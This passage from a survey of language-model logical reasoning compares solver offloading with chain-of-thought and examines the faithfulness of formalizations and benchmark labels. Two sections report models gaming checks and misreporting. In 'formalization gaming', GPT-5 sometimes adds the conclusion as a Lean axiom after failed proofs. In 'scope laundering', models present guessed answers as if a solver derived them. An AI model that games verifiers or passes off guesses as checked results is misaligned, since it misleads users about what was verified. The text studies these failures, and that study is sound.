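The overall scores are higher than the product of the two rates. They match what a system would get by guessing among the five answers whenever its formulas failed. For first-order logic,

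$$0.32 \times 0.8875 + 0.68 \times 0.20 = 0.42,$$

so about a third of that score would be luck. On ProofWriter the order was different, with 95.5% for first-order logic and 63.8% for constraints. Pyke again ran almost every ProofWriter formalization (98.5%) and got about 80% of them right, much as in the 2024 study, which suggests a limit of Pyke more than a quirk of either model.

When GPT-4 chose the formal language for each problem, it scored 96.0% on a mixture of three test sets, compared with 79.7% for the best single language. But the test sets look very different, and the prompt gave typical phrases for each language, such as "X is to the left of Y" for constraints. The model may have done little more than recognize which set a problem came from.

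*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) separates the ability to write valid code from the ability to capture the meaning. In the study, models with downloadable weights translated descriptions of constraints into propositional logic, which has no variables or quantifiers. They wrote in five formats: three Python libraries, ordinary Boolean formulas, and DIMACS, a bare numerical code for solvers. The researchers compared all the combinations of true and false that a formula allows with those that the correct formula allows, rather than checking one answer.

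Models can write valid code most reliably in one format but capture the meaning of a task better in another. On the team's own set of 18 tasks, DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors, about 21% compared with roughly 30% for the other formats. But its average F1 score was only 0.36, compared with 0.58 for the best Python library, CPMpy. On a set of logic puzzles, DIMACS had almost no syntax errors and still scored lowest, at 0.70, while ordinary Boolean formulas scored 0.92. Longer task descriptions improved F1 scores but slightly increased syntax errors.

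Bortolotti and colleagues also found that wrong formulas tended to allow cases they should have ruled out. Their tasks were not deduction problems, but in a deduction problem such formulas would be premises that are too weak. This fits the many unnecessary Uncertain answers that LINC gave in 2023.

### What a valid proof certifies

When a model writes the proof as well as the formulas, Lean checks only that the theorem follows from the axioms, and the English text plays no part. Leaving out the lines that declare the names, a complete and valid proof that Mira owns a lamp can look like this:

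```
axiom h : OwnsLamp Mira
theorem goal : OwnsLamp Mira := h
```

If a model adds the conclusion as an axiom when it translates a problem, Lean accepts the proof, because a statement follows from itself. In mathematics, a shared library of definitions limits how far a formalization can drift from the original. There is no such limit in problems like FOLIO's, because the model invents every predicate and writes every axiom.

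Kim and colleagues tested whether models write unfaithful formulas that make a proof possible when a faithful one would not. They call this "formalization gaming", whatever the model's intention. An earlier team using GPT-4 had obtained valid Lean proofs for only 10 to 15% of problems, so the question mattered little in practice before models improved.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each attempted 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that take three to five reasoning steps. In the basic version, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in Lean in a single pass. It answered True if it could prove the conclusion, False if it could prove the negation, and Uncertain otherwise. If Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in all. The researchers ran everything three times.

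In the two-stage version, the model first wrote only the axioms and the theorem. It then received these again with the original text and was told to write the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem.

| | GPT-5, single pass | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, single pass | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO: accuracy | 85.3% | 69.9% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| FOLIO: Uncertain answers | 43.1% | 26.9% | 42.9% | 36.7% |
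| FOLIO: definite precision | 93.8% | 70.5% | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| FOLIO: same answer in all three runs | 93.6% | 71.9% | 92.1% | 68.3% |
| Multi-LogiEval: accuracy | 72.2% | 59.1% | 70.5% | 65.7% |

Accuracy here covers only code that Lean accepted. In the single-pass FOLIO runs, Lean accepted 98% of GPT-5's code and 95% of DeepSeek-R1's. Multi-LogiEval has no Uncertain labels, so every Uncertain answer on it counts as wrong. Lean certifies only True and False answers. Single-pass precision on these answers was about the same as LINC's 93% with GPT-4, but the newer models answered Uncertain less often than LINC did (43% against 57%).

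Kim and colleagues also pressured the models to find proofs. In "directed" runs, the model had to prove a given answer or report failure, and it received each problem twice, once with True as the answer and once with False. "Nudged" runs added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the worked example of a reported failure. Unless the text contradicts itself, faithful formulas can support at most one of the two proofs. Both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, depending on the model and condition, and for 0 to 4 after the researchers removed eight faulty problems. When asked to prove the wrong answer, the models mostly reported failure. The researchers therefore found no evidence of systematic gaming in single-pass runs.

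### Wrong answers from faithful formulas

Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the formulas behind 124 wrong definite answers from all single-pass conditions and both test sets. It rated 95 (77%) as faithful.

This result is surprising because if the formulas are faithful and the proof is valid, the conclusion follows from the text. Either the official label is wrong, it depends on a different reading of the text, or the judge missed an error.

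Different readings of the question probably explain many of the cases. In 52 of the 95, the official label was False and the model had proved True. For example, the premises of one Multi-LogiEval question, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?", imply that Alex did not get sunburnt. If the question means "if Alex got sunburnt, the weather was sunny", the answer is yes, because an "if … then" statement with a false first part is true in classical logic. The official label follows the other reading, that both things happened, which makes the answer no.

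In one FOLIO example, the premises put Beijing in northern China and the conclusion puts it in southern China. The official label is Uncertain, though most readers would infer False. Kim and colleagues consider the label an error and would change it to False. But as they describe the premises, False follows only with the unstated fact that a city in the north is not also in the south.

Some labels are wrong. GPT-5 gave about seven wrong definite answers per basic run on FOLIO, while the audit by Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 labels in a validation set of the same size. Neither paper compares GPT-5's errors with the corrected labels, but wrong labels could account for many of those errors. A system that was always right would agree with the uncorrected labels only about 92% of the time.

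The judge also missed some real errors, so the true share of faithful formalizations is probably below 77%. In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores and proved True where the label was False, but the judge did not flag the error. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, from this and other parts of the study, and found six missed errors and some false alarms.

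Of the 29 formalizations that the judge rated unfaithful, 11 added a common-sense fact, 4 had a wrong quantifier and only 2 assumed the conclusion. The judge rated 4 of 35 formalizations unfaithful in the basic runs, 8 of 40 in the directed runs and 17 of 49 in the nudged runs. The hint may have encouraged some unfaithful translation, although the numbers are small.

### Translating first and proving second

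Accuracy fell for both models when they had to fix the axioms in one stage and write the proof in a second. The separation also didn't reliably prevent GPT-5 from adjusting the translation to suit the proof, because it often broke the rule. In 107 cases, about 12% of its two-stage runs, it added an axiom while writing the proof. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these. The new axiom was the conclusion itself in 59 cases, a common-sense fact in 17, and made up in 13, and in 12 it contradicted the other axioms. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts at a proof.

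DeepSeek-R1 changed the fixed code in only two cases. Its errors were in the first translation, so comparing the code before and after the proof did not reveal them.

A FOLIO problem about the Olympics shows both patterns. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that winning the most medals in the host city means winning the most medals at those games. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully as a statement about a place, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered Uncertain, and wrote that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial", but still answered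 True.

The official label is True, so the unfaithful translation counts as a success and the faithful one as a failure. The judge also missed DeepSeek-R1's error.

The separation may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. The two-stage prompt told the model to supply a proof, and its only worked example was a successful proof, whereas the single-pass prompt included an Uncertain example. A model that follows the two-stage prompt will try to find a proof even when none exists. The errors fit this explanation. In the two-stage FOLIO runs, 90 of GPT-5's 111 wrong definite answers were on problems labeled Uncertain, compared with 13 of 21 in the basic runs. Kim and colleagues also point out that the model could not go back and correct a poor translation. LINC also separates the two tasks, but Prover9 cannot add an axiom when a proof fails.

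### Testing for faithfulness

**Reference formulas.** If a test set includes correct formulas, a solver can check whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the reference. Measures based on similar wording are easier to compute but don't account for meaning. Equivalence requires both formulas to use the same predicates, so Brunello and colleagues recommend in their survey giving the model the vocabulary and the meaning of each symbol in advance. The test then doesn't cover errors in choosing the vocabulary, which the model has to do itself in ordinary offloading.

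When a reference formula is wrong, a correct translation can be counted as an error. With FOLIO's original formulas and vocabulary, 50.9% of the model Gemma 4 31B's translations counted as correct. With the corrected versions from the audit by Brunello and colleagues, the figure was 74.2%, and 82.7% on the texts that were not ambiguous. Some of the improvement may come from the better vocabulary rather than fairer scoring. An ambiguous sentence causes a similar problem because the reference contains only one of its readings.

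Accuracy on single sentences can overstate accuracy on whole problems. Brunello and colleagues cite accuracy of about 80% for OpenAI's o3-mini in translating single FOLIO sentences. A set of premises averages about six sentences, so if errors were independent, the model would translate all six correctly only 26% of the time ($0.8^6$). A new problem also has no reference translation to check against.

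In **back-translation**, a model turns the formula back into English for comparison with the original sentence. If "every librarian who owns a cat owns a lamp" comes back as "every librarian owns a lamp", the missing condition is easy to see. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which deals with statements about program code, compares the two texts clause by clause in both directions to find lost and added content. It also warns that back-translation does not always reliably show whether the first translation was correct. Checking one sentence at a time misses mismatches between sentences, such as `OwnsCat(x)` in one formula and `HasCat(Mira)` in another, because both turn into good English.

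**Round-trip equivalence.** In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent, so no reference formula is needed. They tested 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. After a model diagnosed the failures and repaired the faulty step, 79% to 86% passed.

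The test's weakness is that it uses the original sentence only in the first translation. It then compares the resulting formula with a second one translated from the first's English paraphrase. If the first formula omits the cat, the paraphrase and the second formula will omit it too, so the formulas agree and the rule passes. A correct formula can also fail because of a poor paraphrase.

The test is still somewhat informative. Rules that failed it had changed meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, according to a rough automatic comparison of the original and back-translated texts. This is presumably because complicated rules cause errors at every step. About 16% of the rules that passed had also changed meaning.

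A second model can check the translation by comparing the formulas directly with the text, but its judgment can depend on the prompt. Amrollahi and colleagues used a model to decide which step of a failed round trip was at fault. On the traffic rules, GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty step in 84% of cases when prompted to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error, but in 9% when prompted to consider all the steps together.

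Judges have been more useful for deciding what people should check. In the FOLIO audit, Brunello and colleagues found that Gemma rejected about 3% of the correct formalizations. It approved around half of all the texts, and more than 97% of those had correct formulas. In a simulation, a reviewer who started with the texts Gemma flagged as doubtful needed to check 20% of them to bring the whole set to 90% accuracy, compared with 76% in random order. Gemma was given the intended meaning of every symbol, whereas the judge in the Lean study had to infer what the models' own predicates meant, which may partly explain why that judge missed more.

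FOLIO's two human auditors also disagreed initially, in 9.1% of cases, about whether the original formulas were correct. Even a published example of a translation error can be mistaken. GPT-3.5 translated "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars" as `-(FromEarth(Marvin) & FromMars(Marvin))`. This is correct, since both the sentence and the formula mean only that he is not from both planets. Lam and colleagues criticize the translation because they read the formula as meaning that he is from neither. Their proposed correction, an exclusive "or", would add the claim that he is from one of them.

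## Same formulas, different reasoner: replacing the prover with the model

A solver that finishes in time makes no mistakes in deduction, so when offloading gives a wrong answer, the error is usually in the formulas. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes this as moving the problem of incorrect reasoning to the translation stage. To find out what the solver contributes, researchers can keep the model's formulas and have the model work out what follows from them. Both then use the same translation, so it can't explain any disagreement between the model and the solver.

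| Solver's answer | Model's answer from the same formulas | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model made an error of deduction |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | The translation is wrong and the model followed it |
| Wrong | Right | The translation is wrong and the model used other information |

The last case can easily happen. If the Mira formulas mix `OwnsCat` and `HasCat`, the solver returns Uncertain, but a model that reads them will probably treat the two predicates as equivalent and correctly answer True. It can also use the English text if that is still in its prompt. A cleaner test would hide the text and give every predicate a meaningless name such as P1. The studies below kept meaningful names. The two oldest also left the text in the prompt, so they mostly show what a model gains from having formulas in addition to the text.

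### Formulas without a solver in 2023 and 2024

In the LINC study's Scratchpad method, the model wrote formulas as in LINC but then gave the label itself, with no steps in between. Olausson and colleagues found that this worked no better than giving the label without any formulas. With StarCoder+ on FOLIO, neither method beat always answering Uncertain.

The ProofWriter results are more informative because the translations there were clearly good. With Prover9 doing the deduction, GPT-3.5 scored 96.4% and GPT-4 98.3%. Scratchpad generated its own formulas of the same kind but did no better than direct answers. The models could translate these problems, but they couldn't go directly from the formulas to the answer.

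*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* repeated the comparison in 2025 with five open models on 81 FOLIO problems. Scratchpad again made little difference. Depending on the model, it got between two fewer and two more answers right than the direct method. But when the nouns in the premises were replaced with implausible ones that left the logic unchanged, Scratchpad beat direct answers with all five models, by 2 to 25 percentage points. Writing formulas may have made the models rely less on what the words suggested.

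Scratchpad also beat LINC with all five models, by 18 to 27 points on the original problems. The models probably wrote poor formulas and then took the answer from the English text. Better deduction can't explain the gap, since no model deduces more reliably than Prover9.

Scratchpad tests only immediate answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also lets the model reason step by step over its formulas. The table shows results for the two strongest of the paper's four models. ContextHub is a set of problems that apply logical rules stated in simple language. The ContextHub figures are for its easier deductive problems.

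| Method | ContextHub, Llama 3.1 70B | ContextHub, GPT-4o Mini | FOLIO, Llama 3.1 70B | FOLIO, GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 50.0% | 44.3% | 69.5% | 64.0% |
| CoT | 67.5% | 59.2% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Formulas, then direct answer | 53.5% | 56.2% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Formulas, then CoT | 65.5% | 63.2% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| Formulas, then Z3 | 91.7% | 90.7% | 70.0% | 62.6% |

Writing formulas first changed the CoT scores by at most four points. On ContextHub, replacing the model with Z3 added more than 26 points, so deduction was the main obstacle. On FOLIO, Z3 scored lower than CoT over the same formulas for all four models. Between 17% and 47% of the FOLIO formalizations didn't run, and Sprague and colleagues used random guesses as the answers for these. If a third of the guesses were right, GPT-4o Mini's formalizations that did run gave the right answer about 72% of the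 time, close to its CoT score. Failed programs therefore explain most of GPT-4o Mini's deficit with Z3, unless the ones that ran came from easier problems.

Sprague and colleagues conclude that CoT is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. Their results on ContextHub and on arithmetic with large numbers support this, but their FOLIO results don't. On the arithmetic, GPT-4o Mini scored 51.5% when it worked through its own program and 70.4% when Python ran the program.

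*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) tested a system in which Llama2-7B gathers facts, translates them into code and passes the code to the solver Clingo. Forcing the model to follow Clingo's syntax cut execution errors from 17.8% to 1.5%, but accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 54.5%, still below CoT. The paper attributes the remaining errors to mistranslation, because CoT gathers facts in the same way and Clingo doesn't make mistakes. However, CoT can also use facts that the model never listed, so some of these errors may come from missing background knowledge.

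Errors in the formulas can also mislead a model that reasons over them. SymbCoT (2024) has a language model translate the problem into formulas and then reason over them without a solver. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) gave SymbCoT's translations to solvers instead. The solvers' answers suggested that the translations were accurate on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, but not on FOLIO or a set of law school admission puzzles. Translation errors were a major source of SymbCoT's own failures on FOLIO and the admission puzzles.

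### Five models on contract clauses

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compares model and solver on real legal text, using problems from ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 non-disclosure agreements. Each problem pairs a passage from an agreement with a hypothesis, for example that the receiving party may keep some confidential information. The labels Entailment, Contradiction and Neutral correspond to True, False and Uncertain.

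The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts, so the team relabeled the problems using the strict logical definitions of True, False and Uncertain. A hypothesis that follows only with an unstated assumption is therefore labeled Neutral.

Each model worked under four conditions.

- Plain. The model received the annotators' guidelines and gave a label.
- Structured. The model received the prompt for formal reasoning but gave a label directly.
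- Own formulas. The model translated the passage and the hypothesis into logic and then reasoned over the formulas itself.
- Z3. The solver determined the label from the formulas.

To write the formulas, the model had to pick out the relevant clauses, use one predicate for expressions with the same meaning, and state assumptions that apply in contracts. If the resulting Z3 program failed, the model could try up to three times to repair it. Programs that still failed, or whose premises contradicted each other, counted as invalid.

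| Model | Plain | Structured | Own formulas | Z3 | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

All five models scored higher when they reasoned over their own formulas than when Z3 reasoned over them. Wang and colleagues also conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but compared with plain answers, this holds only for Claude, Qwen and Llama. The structured prompt without formulas lowered every model's score. A likely reason is that the prompt for formal reasoning calls for assumptions that the strict labels rule out.

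DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama scored near or below 48% with Z3, and the paper reports that always answering Neutral would score 48%. Invalid programs explain much of this. Assuming every invalid program was scored as wrong, the three models' valid programs gave the right answer 57% to 59% of the time.

The next table shows how often each model mistook Neutral for Entailment and the reverse, as a share of all problems.

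| Model | Neutral taken for Entailment: plain | Own formulas | Z3 | Entailment taken for Neutral: plain | Own formulas | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.3% | 8.9% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 17.4% | 7.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 17.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen | 25.9% | 15.4% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama | 30.4% | 18.8% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 27.3% |

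For every model, Z3 gave fewer unsupported Entailments and more unnecessary Neutrals than the model's plain answers did. LINC's errors differed from CoT's in the same way, as expected from logic when translations mostly lose information. The formulas also affected the models' own reasoning. When GPT-OSS reasoned over its formulas, it made about as many errors of each kind as Z3 did, whereas Llama's errors stayed closer to those in its plain answers.

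### Answers that only look like solver output

Wang and colleagues describe three types of failure.

- Scope laundering. The model answers Entailment or Contradiction as if a solver had derived it, but running Z3 on the formulas gives Neutral. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the invalid inputs.
- Implicit constraint blindness. Z3 correctly derives a definite answer, and the model misses it although it has the same formulas. This happened in 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and up to 4.4% for Claude. The models had trouble with general rules inside formulas about existence. For example, `-(exists x. (Librarian(x) & -OwnsLamp(x)))` states that no librarian lacks a lamp, which means that every librarian owns one.
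- Program synthesis failure. The model writes faulty Z3 code, for instance by passing the wrong type of object to a predicate or misplacing a quantifier.

Scope laundering may be partly a result of the instructions. According to the paper, the prompt for the own-formulas condition was to classify each problem "by running the solver", but the model didn't execute any code, so it could only guess what the solver would return. The guess is still misleading, because a reader can't distinguish it from real solver output without running the formulas.

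A laundered answer can be right when the translation left out a fact, because Z3 then answers Neutral, while a model that remembers the contract may correctly answer Entailment. Claude had no invalid programs, so by the reported accuracies it must have been right on at least 8.5% of the problems where Z3 was wrong. On those problems, its answers differed from what its formulas implied. Answering this way raises the score but removes the main benefit of formal reasoning, which is that anyone can check the answer against the formulas.

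### Checking the study's numbers

The paper reports that the team relabeled 400 problems by hand, but its table of new labels adds up to 500: 153 Entailment, 52 Contradiction and 295 Neutral. The team then rewrote some of the Neutral hypotheses so that the passage entailed or contradicted them, which brought the total to 610. If all 110 additions are labeled Entailment or Contradiction, 295 of the 610 problems are Neutral, which gives the 48% baseline.

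But the accuracies don't fit a test set of either size, because no whole number of right answers out of 500 gives 63.1% and none out of 610 gives 53.2%. All 15 accuracies in the conditions without Z3 fit a test set of 553 problems. More than 48% of the problems also seem to be Neutral. With the structured prompt, Llama gave definite answers to Neutral problems that made up 55.0% of the test set, so at least 55% must have been Neutral. Always answering Neutral would then have beaten Z3 with DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama by a clear margin.

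The most important discrepancy is in Claude's results with Z3, where 74.5% accuracy implies errors on 25.5% of problems but the reported types of error add up to only 12.0%. If 12.0% were correct, Z3's accuracy would be 88.0%, higher than the 83.0% Claude reached by reasoning over the formulas itself. The study therefore doesn't firmly establish which method was more accurate for its strongest model. The numbers for DeepSeek and Llama with their own formulas are also inconsistent. The shift from unsupported Entailments to unnecessary Neutrals is more credible because it appears in all five models and in earlier studies.

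### Strict and ordinary readings of "follows"

Relabeling changed 109 labels, 89 of them to Neutral, including 71 from Entailment. In one example, the passage allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The hypothesis follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. That isn't in the passage, though a lawyer might take it for granted.

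The choice of labels can decide which method looks better. Claude's plain answers scored 11.4 points below Z3. Suppose a problem's label was changed from Entailment to Neutral, and Claude answers Entailment while Z3 answers Neutral. Under the original label, Claude gains a right answer and Z3 loses one. With 553 problems in the test set, about 32 such cases among the 71 would put the plain answers ahead. Wang and colleagues don't report scores on the original labels, so the actual number is unknown.

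Even the strict standard depends on judgment, as three examples from the paper show.

- The annotators count "the company may disclose information" as following from "the company must disclose information". A solver can prove this only if a formula states that whatever a contract requires, it also permits.
- They accept that an agreement that grants nothing to "the Recipient" also grants nothing to "the Receiving Party". This requires the unstated assumption that the two are the same.
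- They label "the company may disclose confidential information" Neutral when the premise permits disclosure only to affiliates. If the hypothesis means disclosure to anyone at all, Neutral is right. If it means disclosure to someone, it does follow, just as "Mira owns something" follows from "Mira owns a cat".

Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Most disagreements were between Entailment and Neutral, and a logician settled them. Because the annotators disagreed on 19% of the problems, a difference of a few points between methods may be due to how the logician labeled those problems.

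Some benchmarks use an ordinary reading on purpose. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) includes tests of default reasoning, such as inferring that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. Language models paired with an SMT solver (Z3 is one) did worse on these tests than the same models alone, and often answered "unknown". The pairs scored 59.0% and 52.9% on the two parts of one test, Multi-LogicNMR. The paper attributes this to the monotonic logic of SMT solvers and recommends answer set programming, a formal language with built-in defaults and exceptions. Using a solver therefore doesn't require the strict reading, because solvers exist for other kinds of logic.

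For contracts, the better reading depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what the wording alone guarantees needs the strict reading, while a lawyer giving ordinary advice also needs the usual assumptions. Wang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn a Neutral answer into a definite one. A lawyer could then decide whether to accept those assumptions.

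### Symbolic steps without a solver

A model can also use symbols to organize its reasoning without translating the premises at all. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, number the premises as rules and show the model worked examples in a fixed notation. At each step, the model names the facts and the rule it is using, writes down what they imply, and adds the result to a running list called KB, for "knowledge base". At the end it checks the question against the list. For the Mira problem, the notation would look roughly like this:

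```
# Rule1: Every librarian who owns a cat owns a lamp.
# Rule2: Mira is a librarian.
# Rule3: Mira owns a cat.

# KB = {Mira is a librarian, Mira owns a cat}
=> F(KB(Mira is a librarian, Mira owns a cat), Rule1) => Mira owns a lamp
# KB = {Mira is a librarian, Mira owns a cat, Mira owns a lamp}
=> Validate(Question = Mira owns a lamp, KB(Mira owns a lamp)) = True
```

No program runs F and Validate, although they look like program functions. The model writes the whole text in one pass, including their results.

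| Model | ProofWriter, CoT | ProofWriter, Symbolic-Aided | FOLIO, CoT | FOLIO, Symbolic-Aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8% | 68.7% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 78.7% | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 65.2% |

The notation helped most on ProofWriter's five-step problems, where the difficulty is keeping track of a long deduction. With Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement came from answering True or False less often when the correct answer was Uncertain. The paper's examples of CoT errors include invented rules, a rule applied when one of its conditions wasn't met, and circular reasoning. The running list of facts seems to prevent the circular reasoning, and a test without the list confirmed that it is important. These gains may be smaller for stronger models, since Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that the best models of 2025 nearly solved such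 problems with CoT alone.

Qwen3-14B answered 18 fewer of 204 FOLIO problems correctly with the notation. Nguyen and colleagues explain that CoT benefits from knowledge outside the premises, such as the fact that the tennis player Djokovic is a famous athlete, while the symbolic method uses only the given rules. When a FOLIO problem omits a fact the proof needs, as Harry's does, a model that relies only on the text loses points for the same reason a solver does. Not every model did worse with the notation, though. GPT-4 scored 74.5% on FOLIO with it, compared with 67.6% for CoT in an earlier study.

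Because the premises stay in English, the method avoids errors in translating them into formulas and code that fails to run. But it also lacks the solver's guarantee that each step is valid. If a model wrote that Rule1 and Mira's lamp imply that she owns a cat, the line would have the same form as a valid step, and nothing in the method would reject it.

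## Changing the size, depth and wording of the problem

Researchers can test what makes a problem hard for each method by changing one property of the problem and measuring each method's accuracy. Adding the rule that lamp owners read at night, and asking whether Mira does, makes the Mira problem one step deeper. Replacing "lamp" with "volcano" changes only the wording. If errors add up as in the simple model above, extra steps should mainly hurt CoT and extra sentences should mainly hurt offloading. Changing only one property is hard in practice because deeper problems usually have more sentences too.

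### Deeper proofs

Olausson and colleagues compared the two methods on ProofWriter, using 60 problems at each proof depth from 0 to 5. With GPT-4, LINC's accuracy was at or near 100% at every depth and 98.3% overall. CoT did well on shallow proofs but worse on deeper ones, and scored about 72% overall. With GPT-3.5, LINC was nearly perfect at every depth, while CoT solved some one-step problems and did no better than guessing on longer ones. Even the small StarCoder+ scored about 82% with LINC, about ten points more than GPT-4 with CoT.

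LINC's accuracy with StarCoder+ fell somewhat as proof depth increased. Prover9 finds a five-step proof as reliably as a one-step proof, so Olausson and colleagues attribute the fall to the small model's greater difficulty in translating larger problems.

The comparison was somewhat unfavorable to CoT because all eight worked examples came from FOLIO, whose problems have far fewer premises than the test problems. LINC used FOLIO examples too, but translating 19 sentences is much like translating five. With CoT, the model also has to ignore many irrelevant premises, and the examples hardly showed how to do this.

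ProofWriter's depth labels are reliable, which is not true of every test set. A problem built around a five-step proof may also have a shorter one. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) counted the steps that every proof must include under a stated set of inference rules. Problems labeled depth 5 have an average of 4.7 such steps in ProofWriter but only 2.1 in FLD×2, another generated test set.

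Five-step problems are no longer hard for the best models, even without a solver. Juran and colleagues built harder problems in which every planned step is required and tested newer models on them, also without a solver. The table shows accuracy on problems with a definite answer. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model was set to do.

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
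|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (low) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |

A chain of 13 or more steps is easy for some current models and nearly impossible for others, and more reasoning barely helped gpt-oss. Models differ similarly on other proof tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models complete partly masked proofs. Accuracy fell only gently with proof length for the four best models, and hardly at all for Gemini 3.1. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), somewhat older models had to find the faulty line in a proof, and their accuracy dropped abruptly at larger depths.

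### Proofs with hundreds of steps

Even strong models from 2026 fail on much larger proofs. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on proofs up to depth 22. Each problem is a program in Prolog, a language of facts and rules, and the models had to work out in their own reasoning whether a query is provable. Half of the queries are provable, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

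All eight models did well on shallow problems, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 67% at depth 20. SWI-Prolog, an ordinary Prolog interpreter, solved even the largest problems in about half a second. None of the models is newer than April 2026, so later ones may do better.

These depths are not comparable with ProofWriter's, because most rules in these programs have several conditions. Each condition may need its own proof, so the proof branches. At depth 10, a program has a median of 95 rules, and at depth 22 it has more than 2,400. According to Al-Negheimish and colleagues, the proof needs all of them. A model that applied each rule correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would apply all 95 correctly only 38% of the time. With 2,400 rules and 99.9% accuracy per rule, it would apply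 them all correctly 9% of the time.

Deeper programs are also longer, so the researchers ran a second test to separate depth from length. They asked questions of different depths about the same programs, which had about 2,600 tokens (the word pieces that models process). The table shows the average accuracy of four models with downloadable weights.

| Proof depth | Program grows with depth | Program length fixed |
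|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether a fact appears in the program. Without a solver, models scored about 14 points lower on these questions when the program was longer. At a fixed length, their scores fell another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10.

The test doesn't measure translation, because the problems are already in a formal language. If they were in English, offloading a depth-10 problem to a solver would require translating about 95 rules correctly, plus the facts. At 99.5% accuracy per sentence, a model would get all the rules right only 62% of the time. But the sentences would be short and regular, as in ProofWriter, where translation works very well.

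### Wrong "unprovable" answers

On deep proofs, most models erred by answering "unprovable". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, reporting that support was missing when it was in the program. On the problems that Juran and colleagues built, the wrong answers were again mostly "neutral", their term for Uncertain. In every case they traced by hand, the model reported that a premise was missing when it was in the text.

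This differs from GPT-4's results on FOLIO, where CoT gave many unsupported True and False answers and offloading was more cautious. CoT's typical error therefore depends on the problem as well as the model. The model may fill a gap with a plausible assumption on short problems in everyday language, but on very deep problems it often loses track of the proof and reports that none exists.

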